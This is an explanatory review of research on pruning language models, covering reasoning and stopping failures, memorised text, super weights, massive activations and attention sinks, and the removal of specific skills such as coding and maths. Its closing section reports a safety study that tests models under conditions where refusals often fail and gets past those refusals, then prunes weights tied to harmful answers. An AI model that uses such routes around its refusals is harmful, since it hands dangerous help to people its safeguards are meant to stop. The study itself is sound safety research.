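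Sengupta and colleagues conclude that pruning damages the retrieval of knowledge more than reasoning. But in CoQA, their question-answering test, the model answers conversational questions about a passage in the prompt. This resembles the tasks on which performance held up well in Jin and colleagues' study, so the loss of facts learned in training is a poor explanation for the collapse on CoQA.

The format of the tests is a more likely explanation. All the reasoning tests are multiple choice, where guessing earns 25–50%, while CoQA requires the model to write its answer. Sengupta and colleagues later tested GPT-OSS-20B, a mixture-of-experts model, on CommonsenseQA as well, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The α was 0.52 for CommonsenseQA and 3.53 for CoQA. However, the CommonsenseQA curve starts at only 54% of the intact model's score, so the model had already lost much of its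 performance at low sparsity.

### Protecting the heads that reasoning uses

Multi-step problems require both a correct method and a long, well-formed piece of writing. Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, tried to protect this ability by finding the attention heads it depends on. Their method, Causal Attribution Pruning (CAP), works as follows:

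1. Switch off one attention head at a time and measure how much the model's loss rises on reasoning problems. The problems come from GSM8K (school maths), StrategyQA (yes/no questions that combine several facts) and ARC-Challenge (school science), with 128 or 256 from each.
2. Repeat this on three to five subsets of the problems and take the median, because switching off a head can cause a huge rise on a few examples.
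3. Rescale the results so that the least important head gets a factor of 1 and the most important gets 10.
4. Multiply the size of each weight by its head's factor. MLP weights don't belong to any head, so they get the average factor of the heads in their layer.
5. Remove the lowest-scoring weights across the whole model.

A weight of 0.02 in the most important head scores 0.2, so CAP prunes it later than a weight of 0.15 in the least important head. CAP intervenes on the model and measures what happens. Unlike Wanda, it doesn't use the size of each input.

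These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with accuracy in %:

| Sparsity | Method | GSM8K | StrategyQA | ARC-Challenge | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Intact | 79.5 | 69.5 | 81.1 | 6.23 |
| 10% | Wanda | 59.5 | 65.0 | 68.7 | 8.37 |
| 10% | CAP | 71.5 | 65.5 | 74.2 | 8.44 |
| 20% | Wanda | 72.1 | 60.5 | 43.9 | 8.70 |
| 20% | CAP | 65.4 | 63.1 | 70.8 | 9.57 |
| 50% | Wanda | 1.7 | 51.7 | 8.5 | 55.6 |
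| 50% | CAP | 0.5 | 6.9 | 30.1 | 428.2 |

CAP's biggest advantage was on ARC-Challenge at 20% sparsity, where it scored 70.8% and Wanda scored 43.9%. Sheth and colleagues also tested Mistral-7B-Instruct. Across both models at 10% and 20% sparsity, CAP scored higher than Wanda in nine of the twelve comparisons, but on Mistral the two methods were never more than 1.5 points apart.

Pruning Llama-3 to 50% sparsity with CAP ruined its ability to predict text, raising its perplexity to 428. Sheth and colleagues attribute this to CAP's crude scoring of MLP weights, which depends only on the attention heads in the same layer. On Mistral at the same sparsity, however, CAP beat Wanda on all three benchmarks, scoring 27.3% against Wanda's 11.5% on GSM8K. In informal tests on a mixture-of-experts model, CAP seemed to do worse than Wanda.

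Some of these scores look unreliable. Llama-3 pruned with Wanda scored 59.5% on GSM8K at 10% sparsity but 72.1% at 20%. At 50% sparsity, it scored 8.5% on ARC-Challenge, far below the roughly 25% expected from guessing. Mistral's ARC-Challenge score fell from 55.2% to 34.0% when Wanda removed 10% of its weights, but was 44.7% when Wanda removed half. The scoring counts only a final line in a prescribed format, so a model that solves the problem but writes its answer differently gets no credit. The table probably measures both reasoning and the ability to follow formatting instructions.

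### Failing to reason, or failing to stop

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason but Not to Stop*, separated these kinds of failure. They pruned reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before giving an answer. Then they looked at maths problems that the intact model had solved. For a 7-billion-weight model pruned with SparseGPT, the outcomes were:

| Outcome | 50% sparsity | 60% sparsity |
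|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 91.7% | 77.8% |
| Wrong answer | 4.5% | 5.4% |
| Never finished | 3.8% | 16.8% |

Almost all the extra failures at 60% were answers the model didn't finish within its 16,384-token limit. About 41% of these unfinished attempts already contained the right answer, typically 13% of the way through, but the model kept checking and repeating itself until it ran out of tokens.

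Nguyen and colleagues tested whether pruned models could still recognise when to stop by giving them the intact model's reasoning up to the point where it had stopped. At 60% sparsity, the 7-billion-weight model still assigned a probability of over 0.9 to the marker that ends the reasoning. At 70%, this fell to about 0.04. So at 60% the model could recognise a good stopping point but often failed to reach one on its own. Pruning made it much more likely to get stuck in a loop in its own writing. At 50% sparsity, a repetitive paragraph led to another 28% of the time, compared with 3% for the intact model.

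They also reduced the damage without changing any weights. They calculated the average difference between the model's activations in attempts that finished and in attempts that didn't, then added it to the residual stream while the model was writing. This made more attempts finish and raised accuracy across six models, so the remaining weights could still recover some of the accuracy lost to pruning.

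Failing to stop doesn't explain every lost answer. At 60% sparsity, most of the unfinished attempts didn't contain the right answer. On AIME-25, a set of hard competition problems, quadrupling the token limit cut the share of unfinished attempts at 50% sparsity from 42.5% to 12.5%. Accuracy hardly changed, so the attempts that finished late must mostly have been wrong.

### Text the model has memorised

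Language models can recite some of their training text word for word. Gupta, Waghela and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning as a Defense*, tested whether magnitude pruning reduces this in Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion weights. For each of 5,000 passages from the training data, they gave the model the opening and checked whether it produced the rest exactly.

The intact 12-billion-weight model recited 2.2% of the passages. After pruning removed 35–45% of the weights in each layer, it recited 1.6%, and its perplexity rose from 7.42 to 8.06. The smallest model lost a much larger share of its memorised text with far less pruning. With 10–15% of its weights removed, the share of passages it recited fell from 0.65% to 0.16%, and its perplexity rose from 24.41 to 28.45.

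The intact 410-million-weight model recites about 1.5% of passages in the results for lighter pruning but about 0.5% in the results for heavier pruning. The two figures should match, because the intact model has not been pruned. For the small models, this unexplained variation is as large as some of the effects of pruning, so those effects are uncertain.

Exact recitation is also easy to disrupt. If a model has a 99.9% chance of getting each token right, it completes a 50-token passage 95% of the time. If pruning lowers that chance to 99%, the model succeeds only 61% of the time. A sharp fall in recitation can therefore come from a slightly higher chance of error at each token, while most of the passage is still stored in the weights.

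Pruning only the attention matrices reduced recitation the most. In the 12-billion-weight model, recitation fell to 0.8%, but perplexity rose to 10.79, the largest increase of any variant. Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, disrupted recitation more selectively without removing any weights. They made each position in one layer attend only to itself, so that attention couldn't bring in information from earlier text. In GPT-Neo 1.3B, doing this to a layer in the last quarter of the model greatly reduced recitation with little effect on benchmark scores, but doing it to an early layer damaged the model's general abilities.

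Merullo and colleagues suppressed recitation of memorised text by editing only MLP matrices, so the text may not be stored in the late attention layers. Reciting a passage probably needs both attention and MLPs, with attention keeping track of the exact wording so far. Disrupting either one would then stop the recitation, wherever the text is stored.

### When the average hides changes

Half-pruned LLaMA-2-70B scored within 0.1 points of the original on seven simple tasks, but the scores don't measure how many individual answers changed. If an intact model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and the pruned model gets five of those wrong and five others right, accuracy is still 80% even though ten answers have changed.

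Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2025), in *As easy as PIE*, measured these changes in two older and much smaller kinds of language model, BERT and BiLSTM, which they used to classify texts. They trained 30 copies of each intact and pruned model, took the majority answer from each group, and counted the texts where the two majorities differed. These are the results for BERT with the pruning method that generally preserved accuracy best, which scores weights by weight times gradient, as SNIP does, and retrains the model between rounds:

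| Dataset | Texts with a different answer, 20% sparsity | 50% sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 3% | 5% |
| IMDB (is a film review positive?) | 4% | 10% |
| Reuters (topics of news articles) | 5% | 6% |
| AAPD (topics of documents, 54 possible) | 29% | 37% |

The AAPD figures are high partly because a document can have several topics, and a difference on any one of them counts.

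The texts whose answers changed after pruning were generally longer and harder to read than the rest. They also included many of the training examples that most influence how well the model handles new data. The intact model did worse on these texts too, so pruning seems to change answers mainly where the model already did poorly.

Accuracy also fell much more on these texts than on the whole dataset, partly because the researchers selected texts where the answers differed. Two groups of 30 intact models would disagree on some texts too, so pruning may not be responsible for every change. The researchers retrained the models after pruning, but language models pruned by Wanda or SparseGPT usually aren't retrained.

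### Looking at features inside a pruned model

Test scores can't show which parts of a model's internal processing have changed, so researchers look inside the model with *sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to represent a model's activations as a combination of a few *features* from a large dictionary. Some features are easy to interpret, for example because they are active only on text about one topic.

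Borobia and colleagues trained autoencoders on intact and pruned versions of three small models. For Gemma 3 1B, the dictionary had 9,216 features, of which 64 could be active at once. They counted a feature as surviving if it and a feature in the pruned model's dictionary were each other's nearest match, with a cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two directions align) of at least 0.7.

The main result of one study, which the researchers call counter-intuitive, is that rare features survived pruning far better than frequent ones. In Gemma 3 1B with 30% of its weights removed by magnitude, 76.0% of the rarest fifth of features survived, but only 14.6% of the most frequent fifth. Rarer features survived more often in nearly all of the 17 comparisons. The researchers suggest that common features depend on weights that many features share, so pruning is more likely to disturb them.

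Pruning had badly damaged that version of Gemma, raising its perplexity more than fivefold. Llama 3.2 1B is a better test because removing 30% of its weights with Wanda did much less damage. The pattern was the same but weaker, with 95.7% of the rarest features surviving, compared with 56.5% of the most frequent.

The comparison has a deeper problem. When Borobia and colleagues trained two autoencoders on the same model from different random starting points, fewer than 4% of the features matched. But about 52% matched between the intact Gemma and the version with 30% of its weights removed by magnitude, so pruning the model seems to change the learned features much less than retraining the autoencoder does. They see this large difference as evidence that the matches are real.

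A more likely reason is that the autoencoders for the intact and pruned models began from the same random starting point. Rarely active features get few updates in training, so they would stay close to where they started and match across the two autoencoders. They could then appear to survive even if pruning had destroyed whatever they responded to. Comparing autoencoders trained from different starting points would test this.

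Borobia and colleagues also tested whether features that survive pruning matter more to the model. They switched off one feature at a time and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. In the intact Gemma 3 1B, the average change was 0.695 for the 100 features with the best matches and 0.696 for the 100 with the worst. The other models and pruned versions also showed almost no difference. They conclude that whether a feature survives doesn't predict how much it matters.

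This result may also come from the way it was measured. The experiment switched off a feature by replacing the model's activations with the autoencoder's version of them, minus that feature. The autoencoder for the intact Gemma misses about 37% of the variation in the activations, so the replacement disturbs the model even with every feature switched on. If the measure includes this disturbance, as the paper's description suggests, the disturbance could easily hide the effect of one feature.

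Reusing an autoencoder trained on the intact model avoids having to match dictionaries. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, did this with GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B after Wanda had removed half their weights. The old autoencoders worked nearly as well as new ones trained on the pruned models.

But an autoencoder can still reconstruct a model's activations accurately even after the model can no longer predict text. Borobia and colleagues applied an existing autoencoder to Gemma 3 1B after Wanda had removed half the model's weights. The autoencoder missed 2.4% of the variation in the activations, up from 1.1% before pruning, while the model's perplexity rose more than 500-fold.

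### Does the order of loss show where abilities are stored?

The order in which abilities fail is evidence of how many weights they need and how much damage they can tolerate, but it is much weaker evidence of where they are stored. Jin and colleagues attribute in-context learning to a "remarkably small set of weights", but at 60% sparsity LLaMA-13B still has about 5 billion weights. SparseGPT chose them to preserve the output of every layer, not in-context learning, and then changed their values. Like any compression test, the experiment shows that this set is sufficient, not that it is the only sufficient set.

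The deleted weights did not necessarily store what the model forgot. Pruning introduces small errors throughout the model, which can make a wrong answer slightly more probable than the right one. Some lost answers may also come back after a little more training or a change to the activations, in which case the remaining weights still held much of what the model needed.

Jin and colleagues found some evidence of where abilities are stored by pruning only the attention matrices or only the MLP matrices of LLaMA-13B. Removing 60% of the MLP weights reduced trivia accuracy by 14% more than removing 60% of the attention weights, while the two did about equal harm to in-context learning. The MLP has about twice as many weights as attention, so removing 60% of each took out about twice as many from the MLP, which may explain some of the difference on trivia. It can't easily explain why in-context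 learning showed no difference, so facts do seem to depend more heavily on the MLP. But the MLP holds about two-thirds of the model's weights, so this doesn't narrow down their location much.

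## Why does removing a few particular weights break some models?

In some language models, a single weight in an early MLP helps produce an enormous activation that almost every later layer depends on. Setting that weight to zero leaves the model unable to write coherent text, even though removing thousands of other large weights has little effect.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found a single weight in LLaMA-7B whose removal breaks the model. Setting it to zero raised perplexity on WikiText from 5.67 to 1,211 and lowered average accuracy on seven tasks from 70.1% to 35.1%, when guessing would score about 29%. When they restored it and removed the 7,000 largest other weights instead, some of them larger than the one they restored, perplexity was 6.08 and accuracy 69.2%. They call weights like this *super weights*. Most of the models they examined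 had three or fewer, and none had more than six.

### A few enormous activations

The explanation starts with *massive activations*, a few numbers in the residual stream that are thousands of times larger than the rest. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reported them earlier the same year. When the input is a short sentence, a middle layer of LLaMA-2-7B has about 40,000 activations with a median size of 0.2. At most four of them are massive, and the largest is around 2,600. Each token has a list of 4,096 activations, whose positions are called *channels*. The massive activations always occur in channels 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. The outlier channels that motivated Wanda are a different phenomenon. They are large for many tokens, and none of them is a channel with massive activations.

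Mingjie Sun and colleagues tested these massive activations by overwriting them in the layer where they first appear. Setting all four to zero made perplexity infinite and cut average accuracy from 68.95% to 36.75%, while zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no harm. But when they replaced each massive activation with its average over 100 other texts, perplexity stayed at 5.47 and accuracy at 68.94%. The model works only if these activations are huge, but their values don't depend on the text in any way that matters, so they act like a bias term.

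### How one weight makes a huge activation

In LLaMA models and many others, each MLP has three matrices, called gate, up and down. For each neuron, the gate and up matrices each compute a number from the token's normalised list. The gate number passes through a function that leaves large positive values almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. The MLP multiplies the result by the up number to get the neuron's value, and the down matrix turns all the neurons' values into an update for the residual stream.

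Because of this multiplication, a neuron's value can grow with the square of its input. Suppose one input channel has the value *x*, and a neuron's weights for it are 2 in the gate matrix and 3 in the up matrix. If *x* is 2, the neuron's value is about 4 × 6 = 24. If *x* is 8, it is about 16 × 24 = 384, so an input four times larger gives a value 16 times larger. A large weight in the down matrix, the super weight, then amplifies the value further. *House of Cards* (2024) traces massive activations to the neurons' values, so the gate and up matrices are part of the cause too.

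Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced this process in Llama-3.2-1B in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*. When the first token of a random sequence reached the second layer's MLP, channel 894 was 8.8, and every other channel was below 2 in magnitude. When that channel is large, neuron 1417 determines almost the whole output, whose largest values reach about 400.

Findings about LLaMA-2-7B agree especially well. The super weight that Yu and colleagues found connects neuron 7890 to channel 2533 in the second layer. Mingjie Sun and colleagues had already found a massive activation in the same layer and channel. Mao and colleagues used a different method to look for the neurons that dominate that layer's output and found two, including neuron 7890.

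The first token sets off this process because it has no earlier tokens to attend to, so attention applies the same transformation to it in every text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, report that this transformation pushes the token towards the direction that the early MLP amplifies. In seven models, they put each token in the vocabulary first in turn, and at least 98% of the tokens produced massive activations. Full stops and line breaks can also produce them because in early layers they attend mostly to themselves.

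### What later layers do with it

A value of 2,600 stays in the running sum until another part of the model cancels it. According to Shangwen Sun and colleagues, the middle layers usually change the affected channels by only a hundredth or a thousandth of that amount. Near the end, one or a few parts remove the massive activation by adding values of about the same size and opposite sign, before the model predicts the next token.

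In between, it affects every layer through normalisation. Before each attention part and each MLP, the model divides a token's list by its root mean square, a measure of the list's typical size. In LLaMA-2-7B, the first token's two massive activations average about 2,557 and −1,507, which makes the root mean square of the 4,096 numbers about 46. Leaving out a learned rescaling, normalisation turns those two into 55 and −32, and an ordinary value of 0.2 into 0.004. Whatever the first token was, its normalised list therefore has the same two large numbers and values close to zero almost everywhere else.

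The attention heads then compute nearly the same key for the first token in every text, and many heads learn queries that match it. These heads give the first token most of their attention, a pattern researchers call an *attention sink*. In Llama-3.2-1B, the first token received 89% of the attention in the layer after the massive activation appeared. The value vector the heads copy from this token is also nearly constant, so a head that attends to it adds roughly the same small update each time. This lets the head have little effect when no other token is useful to it.

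Shangwen Sun and colleagues tested this explanation by training 7-billion-weight models from scratch, some with a gate on each head that could turn down its output depending on the current token. In the gated models, the attention sinks almost vanished and the largest activation was 186 instead of 3,818, while perplexity stayed at 10.1. So heads without gates seem to use the sink to switch off their output. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* gives a related account, in which sinks and massive activations together stop attention from mixing the tokens' information too much.

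Mao and colleagues describe channel 894 as controlling the massive activation. When they set it to −7.5 or lower, the first token's share of attention fell from 89% to about 46%, but the share stayed near 89% for every value above about −2.5, including zero. Setting the channel to an ordinary value therefore did not remove the sink, so other channels must help trigger it.

Without its super weight, a model gives much more probability to common words and punctuation. In LLaMA-7B, removing the weight roughly doubled the probability of "the" and raised that of a comma tenfold. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with 81.4% probability. After Yu and colleagues removed the weight, the top prediction was "the", at 9.0%.

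The massive activation explains only part of this damage. When Yu and colleagues removed the super weight but restored the activation it produces, accuracy rose from 35.1% to 50.1%, recovering less than half of the loss, and perplexity was still 721. The weight feeds the same channel for every token, so some of the harm may come through tokens whose activations they didn't restore.

### Do all models have super weights?

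Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the removal experiment on ten models. For five of them they used published coordinates, which Yu and colleagues had found by looking for spikes in activations. For the other five they removed the two largest weights in the down matrices. ARC-Easy is a set of school science questions, mostly with four options:

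| Model | Weights removed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | ARC-Easy before | ARC-Easy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2, published | 13.09 | 47,951 | 60.6% | 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2, published | 9.59 | 42,024 | 73.3% | 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6, published | 9.48 | 3,543 | 81.9% | 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1, published | 8.08 | infinite | 80.3% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3, published | 7.44 | infinite | 80.8% | 25.1% |
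| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2 largest | 8.92 | 8.92 | 82.3% | 82.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2 largest | 9.51 | 9.51 | 74.5% | 74.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 largest | 11.96 | 11.96 | 66.3% | 66.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 2 largest | 12.21 | 12.21 | 76.8% | 76.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 2 largest | 24.08 | 24.04 | 85.9% | 85.8% |

Removing super weights sharply raised perplexity in all five models with published coordinates, by 3,663-fold in OLMo-1B and about 4,400-fold in OLMo-7B. OLMo-7B still answered most of the science questions, possibly because answering them doesn't require it to write text. The experiment also removed only two of the four super weights that Yu and colleagues list for that model.

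Subramanian and colleagues conclude from the other five models that the damage doesn't occur in all language models. But those five may still have super weights, because the experiment removed the largest weights and a super weight needn't be one of them. LLaMA-7B has a super weight, yet removing 7,000 of its largest other weights did little harm. A test that removed only its two largest weights could easily have missed the super weight and found no effect. To find one, a researcher has to look for a neuron with an unusually large value and a channel where the MLP's output is unusually large, then remove the weight that connects them.

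At least two of the five models do depend on massive activations. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, set these activations to zero in a wide range of models. Perplexity rose from 9.07 to 6,249 in Llama-3.2-1B and from 7.26 to 18,441 in Llama-3.2-3B. Some set of weights must produce those activations, and work by Mao and colleagues suggests that in Llama-3.2-1B they are among the weights that carry neuron 1417's output. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Mao and colleagues found three neurons that produce the activations together. A model like that might have no single critical weight, because removing a weight from one neuron would leave the other two working.

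Some models do seem to lack super weights, but other experiments show this better. Owen and colleagues found no massive activations at all in OLMo-2-7B, and zeroing those in Gemma-2-9B raised perplexity only from 6.38 to 7.09. Mixture-of-experts models vary as well. *Language models are getting harder to kill* (Wesel, 2025), from the AI company Ceramic, reports a search for activation spikes in several such models. Every model had candidate super weights, but only Qwen3-MoE stopped writing coherent text when Wesel removed them. Its three critical weights are in the three experts that an earlier study, *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025), had found to be essential. According to that study, the essential experts are the same in the base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of the model, so they form before the later stages of training.

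### Training only the important weights

Yu and colleagues locate super weights with a single prompt, reasoning that these weights respond to every input. Wesel found that a single prompt can mislead, because some spikes in the mixture-of-experts models appeared with one demonstration prompt but disappeared when averaged over 100 varied ones. Subramanian and colleagues ran OLMo-1B on 1,000 random WikiText passages and recorded which weights produced the largest spikes in each. Nine weights did so in every passage, and the next most consistent did so in only 63%. This is good evidence that the spikes come from the model rather than from particular texts, but it doesn't show that all nine weights are critical, since the published list for OLMo-1B has only two.

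They then asked whether weights that matter so much are also a good place to teach a model something new. They trained OLMo-1B on ARC-Easy questions while freezing all but a chosen set of weights:

| Weights trained | Accuracy on ARC-Easy |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 60.65% |
| 100 super weights | 25.30% |
| 4,096 super weights | 26.30% |
| 4,096 super weights and their neighbours in the matrix | 25.59% |
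| 4,096 random weights in the down matrices | 64.18% |
| A small add-on that adjusts every weight in the down matrices | 68.77% |

Training only the super weights lowered the model's score to about 25%, the level of guessing. Training the same number of random weights in the same matrices improved the model. The random test was run only once, on one model, but the 38-point gap is too large to be explained by which random weights were chosen.

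However, "super weights" has a much looser meaning in this experiment than in the removal experiments. OLMo-1B has two published super weights, so nearly all of the 4,096 must be other weights, which the paper's results describe as the largest by magnitude. The experiment is better evidence about training a model's largest weights than about the few whose removal breaks it.

Subramanian and colleagues attribute the collapse to large, uncoordinated changes: more than a third of the trained weights changed by over 10%, while the weights around them stayed fixed. A modest change to a true super weight probably doesn't explain the collapse, because accuracy improved slightly when Yu and colleagues scaled up the super weights in several models. The weights a model most needs in order to function aren't necessarily the best place to store a new skill.

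### What does a super weight store?

Although a super weight is necessary for almost everything a model does, there is little reason to think that this one number holds any particular ability. The massive activation it helps to produce can be replaced by a constant without any loss, and a constant can't carry a fact about Peru or a step in a calculation. The activation keeps the heads and normalisation steps working in the range that training adapted them to, while the other weights do the computation that differs from text to text.

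Models can learn to predict text well without massive activations. Shangwen Sun and colleagues retrained their 7-billion-weight model with a different way of normalising its activations, which cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 92 and barely changed perplexity, from 10.1 to 10.0. In a smaller test, Mingjie Sun and colleagues gave GPT-2's attention heads an explicit constant to attend to, and the trained model performed as well as usual without massive activations. These results support the view that LLaMA-7B breaks without its super weight because its other weights learned to rely on it.

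Some abilities also seem to survive, at least in part, when the model can no longer write. After Wesel removed Qwen3-MoE's three critical weights, the model answered questions with strings of repeated symbols. It still scored above chance on MMLU when the test compared only the probabilities of the four answer letters, so the remaining weights held some of the knowledge needed to pick the right letter.

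Super weights can mislead researchers who use pruning to find where a model stores an ability. If the top-scoring weights for arithmetic include a super weight, removing them will ruin the model's arithmetic, but also its French and its spelling. A researcher who tests only arithmetic would wrongly conclude that those weights store the model's arithmetic ability.

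## Can one ability be removed while the others are kept?

Researchers have removed most of a model's skill at coding, maths or writing harmful answers while doing much less damage to its other abilities. The other abilities usually get worse too, and in one test researchers couldn't separate factual recall from the rest at all.

The method turns ordinary pruning around, by removing the weights that score highest on texts that use the ability.

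### Subtracting what other tasks need

Removing all the top weights for maths ruins the whole model, because many of them are also top weights for everything else. Researchers therefore score the weights on general text too, and remove only the *set difference*, meaning the weights that rank high for maths but not for general text.

Suppose that in a row of ten weights, the top three for maths problems are weights 2, 5 and 9, and the top three for reading questions are weights 5, 7 and 9. To try to remove maths while keeping reading, pruning removes only weight 2, because it is the only weight on the maths list that is not also on the reading list.

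The result depends on how long the lists are. If weight 2 came fourth for reading, a reading list of four would protect it and the method would remove nothing. When Orgad and colleagues applied the method to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, their removal list held the top 0.004% of weights for harmful answers, and their protection list held the top 0.07% for general tasks. They chose these lengths by trying many combinations on a separate set of examples.

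A set difference also leaves out many of the weights the ability uses. Weights 5 and 9 matter for maths as much as weight 2 does, and they stay in the model only because they also matter for reading.

### Coding is easier to separate than Python

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, removed whole neurons instead of single weights. They scored each neuron by dividing the average size of its activation on computer code by the average size on general text, instead of subtracting one from the other. A neuron that averages 0.6 on code and 0.1 on general text scores 6. One that averages 2.0 on code and 1.0 on general text scores only 2, so it is removed later, although it is more active on code.

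Researchers removed 2% of the MLP neurons, recalculated the scores on the pruned model, and repeated this until no neurons were left. Recalculating helps because other parts of a model sometimes take over the work of a removed part. After each step, they measured how often the model's top prediction matched the actual next token.

In OPT-6.7B, removing enough neurons to cut accuracy on code by about 80% also cut accuracy on general text by 20%. When pruning stopped at a 5% loss on general text, accuracy on code had fallen by only about 35%. The damage grew fairly smoothly as pruning removed more neurons, so no cutoff separated the coding neurons from the general ones.

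Next-token accuracy is a rough measure of coding skill. A model that loses 35% of its next-token accuracy on code might be unable to write a working program, or it might have lost only its familiarity with how code looks. Pochinkov and Schoots raise this question but don't answer it.

Researchers found it harder to remove Python while keeping other programming languages, probably because Python shares loops, functions and much of its vocabulary with them. A neuron that helps with one language will often help with the others. In an image classifier, by contrast, recognising birds separated well from recognising everything else. Whether an ability can be removed on its own therefore depends on which other abilities the researcher wants to keep.

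It also depended on which part of the model they pruned. This table gives the largest gap they found, in percentage points, between the loss of accuracy on code and the loss on general text:

| Neurons removed | OPT-1.3B | Galactica-1.3B | RoBERTa-355M | Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 59.6 | 52.4 | 58.3 | 46.2 |
| Attention | 28.4 | 41.7 | 41.5 | 46.6 |

MLP neurons were more specialised in every model except Pythia. Pythia is the only one of the four trained without *dropout*, which switches off random activations during training so that a network doesn't rely too heavily on any one of them. Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that dropout makes neurons more specialised, though they had expected the opposite because dropout should encourage a network to keep backup copies. The four models also differ in their training data and design, so this comparison can't show whether dropout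 caused the difference.

Removing toxic language did less damage to a model's other abilities than removing coding did. When Pochinkov and Schoots removed 0.5% of the MLP neurons and 0.5% of the attention neurons from LLaMA-2-7B, the share of its comments that were toxic fell from 1.5% to zero, while its MMLU accuracy fell only from 33.6% to 33.0%. But the model rarely wrote toxic comments before pruning, so there was much less to remove.

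### Maths

Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Math Neurosurgery*, looked for the weights responsible for maths. Their method, MathNeuro, scores weights as Wanda does, once on maths problems from GSM8K and once on a general test, either MMLU or the reading exam RACE. In each layer, it selects the weights that score in the top few per cent on maths but not on the general test.

Christ and colleagues tested the method on five models with 1 to 8 billion weights. Without the subtraction, removing Wanda's top maths weights destroyed reading and general knowledge along with maths. Removing even the top 0.01% destroyed maths. With the subtraction, the models could no longer do maths, but their scores on RACE and MMLU fell only about as much as they did after removing the same number of random weights.

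In Llama 3.2 1B, the method worked best when both lists held the top 15%. After the subtraction, between 1.51% and 1.84% of the model's weights (around 20 million) were left to remove, depending on the general test. So well over half of the top maths weights were also top weights for the general test.

The pruned models may have failed GSM8K because they could no longer write long answers, rather than because they had lost the ability to do maths. That would affect GSM8K, which requires a written solution, but not RACE and MMLU, which are multiple choice. This explanation is less likely because the models also failed MathQA, a multiple-choice maths test, and mostly kept their ability to predict ordinary Wikipedia text.

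Christ and colleagues found roughly equal numbers of maths weights in every layer and concluded that models spread maths throughout their weights. But their method makes this result likely. It takes the same percentage of top weights from each layer and excludes those that are also top weights on the general test, so the counts can differ only if this overlap varies between layers. Ranking the weights across the whole model would have been a better test of whether maths sits in particular layers.

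They also ran the method on two random samples of problems and compared the weights it chose. With 100 or more problems in each sample, about 95% of the weights were the same. The ranking is clearly reproducible, but the large overlap isn't surprising, because half of each score is the size of the weight, which doesn't depend on the problems.

Christ and colleagues also tried making the maths weights slightly larger instead of removing them, multiplying them by 1.1 in the smaller models and 1.01 in the largest. Scores on GSM8K rose by 4–17%, and scores on RACE and MMLU barely changed. This is better evidence than removal that the weights contribute to maths, because many changes can damage a skill but few improve it. But the gains were only 3 to 6 percentage points on 200 test questions, or 6 to 12 more right answers. They also tried several multipliers and list lengths and reported the best,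 which would inflate the gains somewhat. Enlarging random weights also helped some of the models.

Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, looked for maths and coding neurons in models specialised for those subjects. They scored each MLP neuron by how much more active it was on the target subject than on question answering and everyday conversation. Removing the highest-scoring 10% of neurons cut accuracy on that subject to nearly zero, and the models often wrote nonsense. Removing the lowest-scoring neurons did far less harm. With the lowest-scoring 35% gone, the 7-billion-weight maths model still solved 58% of GSM8K's problems, compared with 94% when intact.

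Question answering and conversation stayed fairly stable when the top 10% were removed. However, Siam and colleagues measured how close in meaning the pruned model's replies were to the original model's, not whether they were correct. Their result supports the idea of specialised neurons, but it is weaker evidence than MathNeuro's that the other abilities survived.

### Harmful answers

Orgad and colleagues found that another ability, writing answers that would help someone do harm, depends on a much smaller set of weights. Chat models normally refuse to write such answers, so the researchers tested them in eight conditions where the safeguards often fail. An automated judge scored each answer from 0 (a refusal or nothing useful) to 1 (a complete and specific harmful answer).

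They scored weights with signed SNIP on 412 harmful requests and answers, protected the weights that mattered most for 412 ordinary instructions, and then removed only about 0.0005–0.001% of each model's weights. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, that is roughly 40,000 to 80,000 of 8 billion weights, more than a thousand times smaller than the share MathNeuro removed.

The table shows how two of the models changed. The harmful-answer scores come from one of the milder conditions. The last three rows show whether each model still understood harm, measured after the researchers got past any refusals.

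| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B, intact | Llama-3.1-8B, pruned | Qwen2.5-14B, intact | Qwen2.5-14B, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Trivia questions | 68% | 64% | 69% | 65% |
| Average of reasoning tests | 63% | 58% | 66% | 62% |
| Perplexity on WikiText | 6.8 | 7.1 | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| Explains why a request is harmful (1 to 5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
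| Recognises harmful requests | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Recognises harmless requests | 98% | 68% | 100% | 88% |

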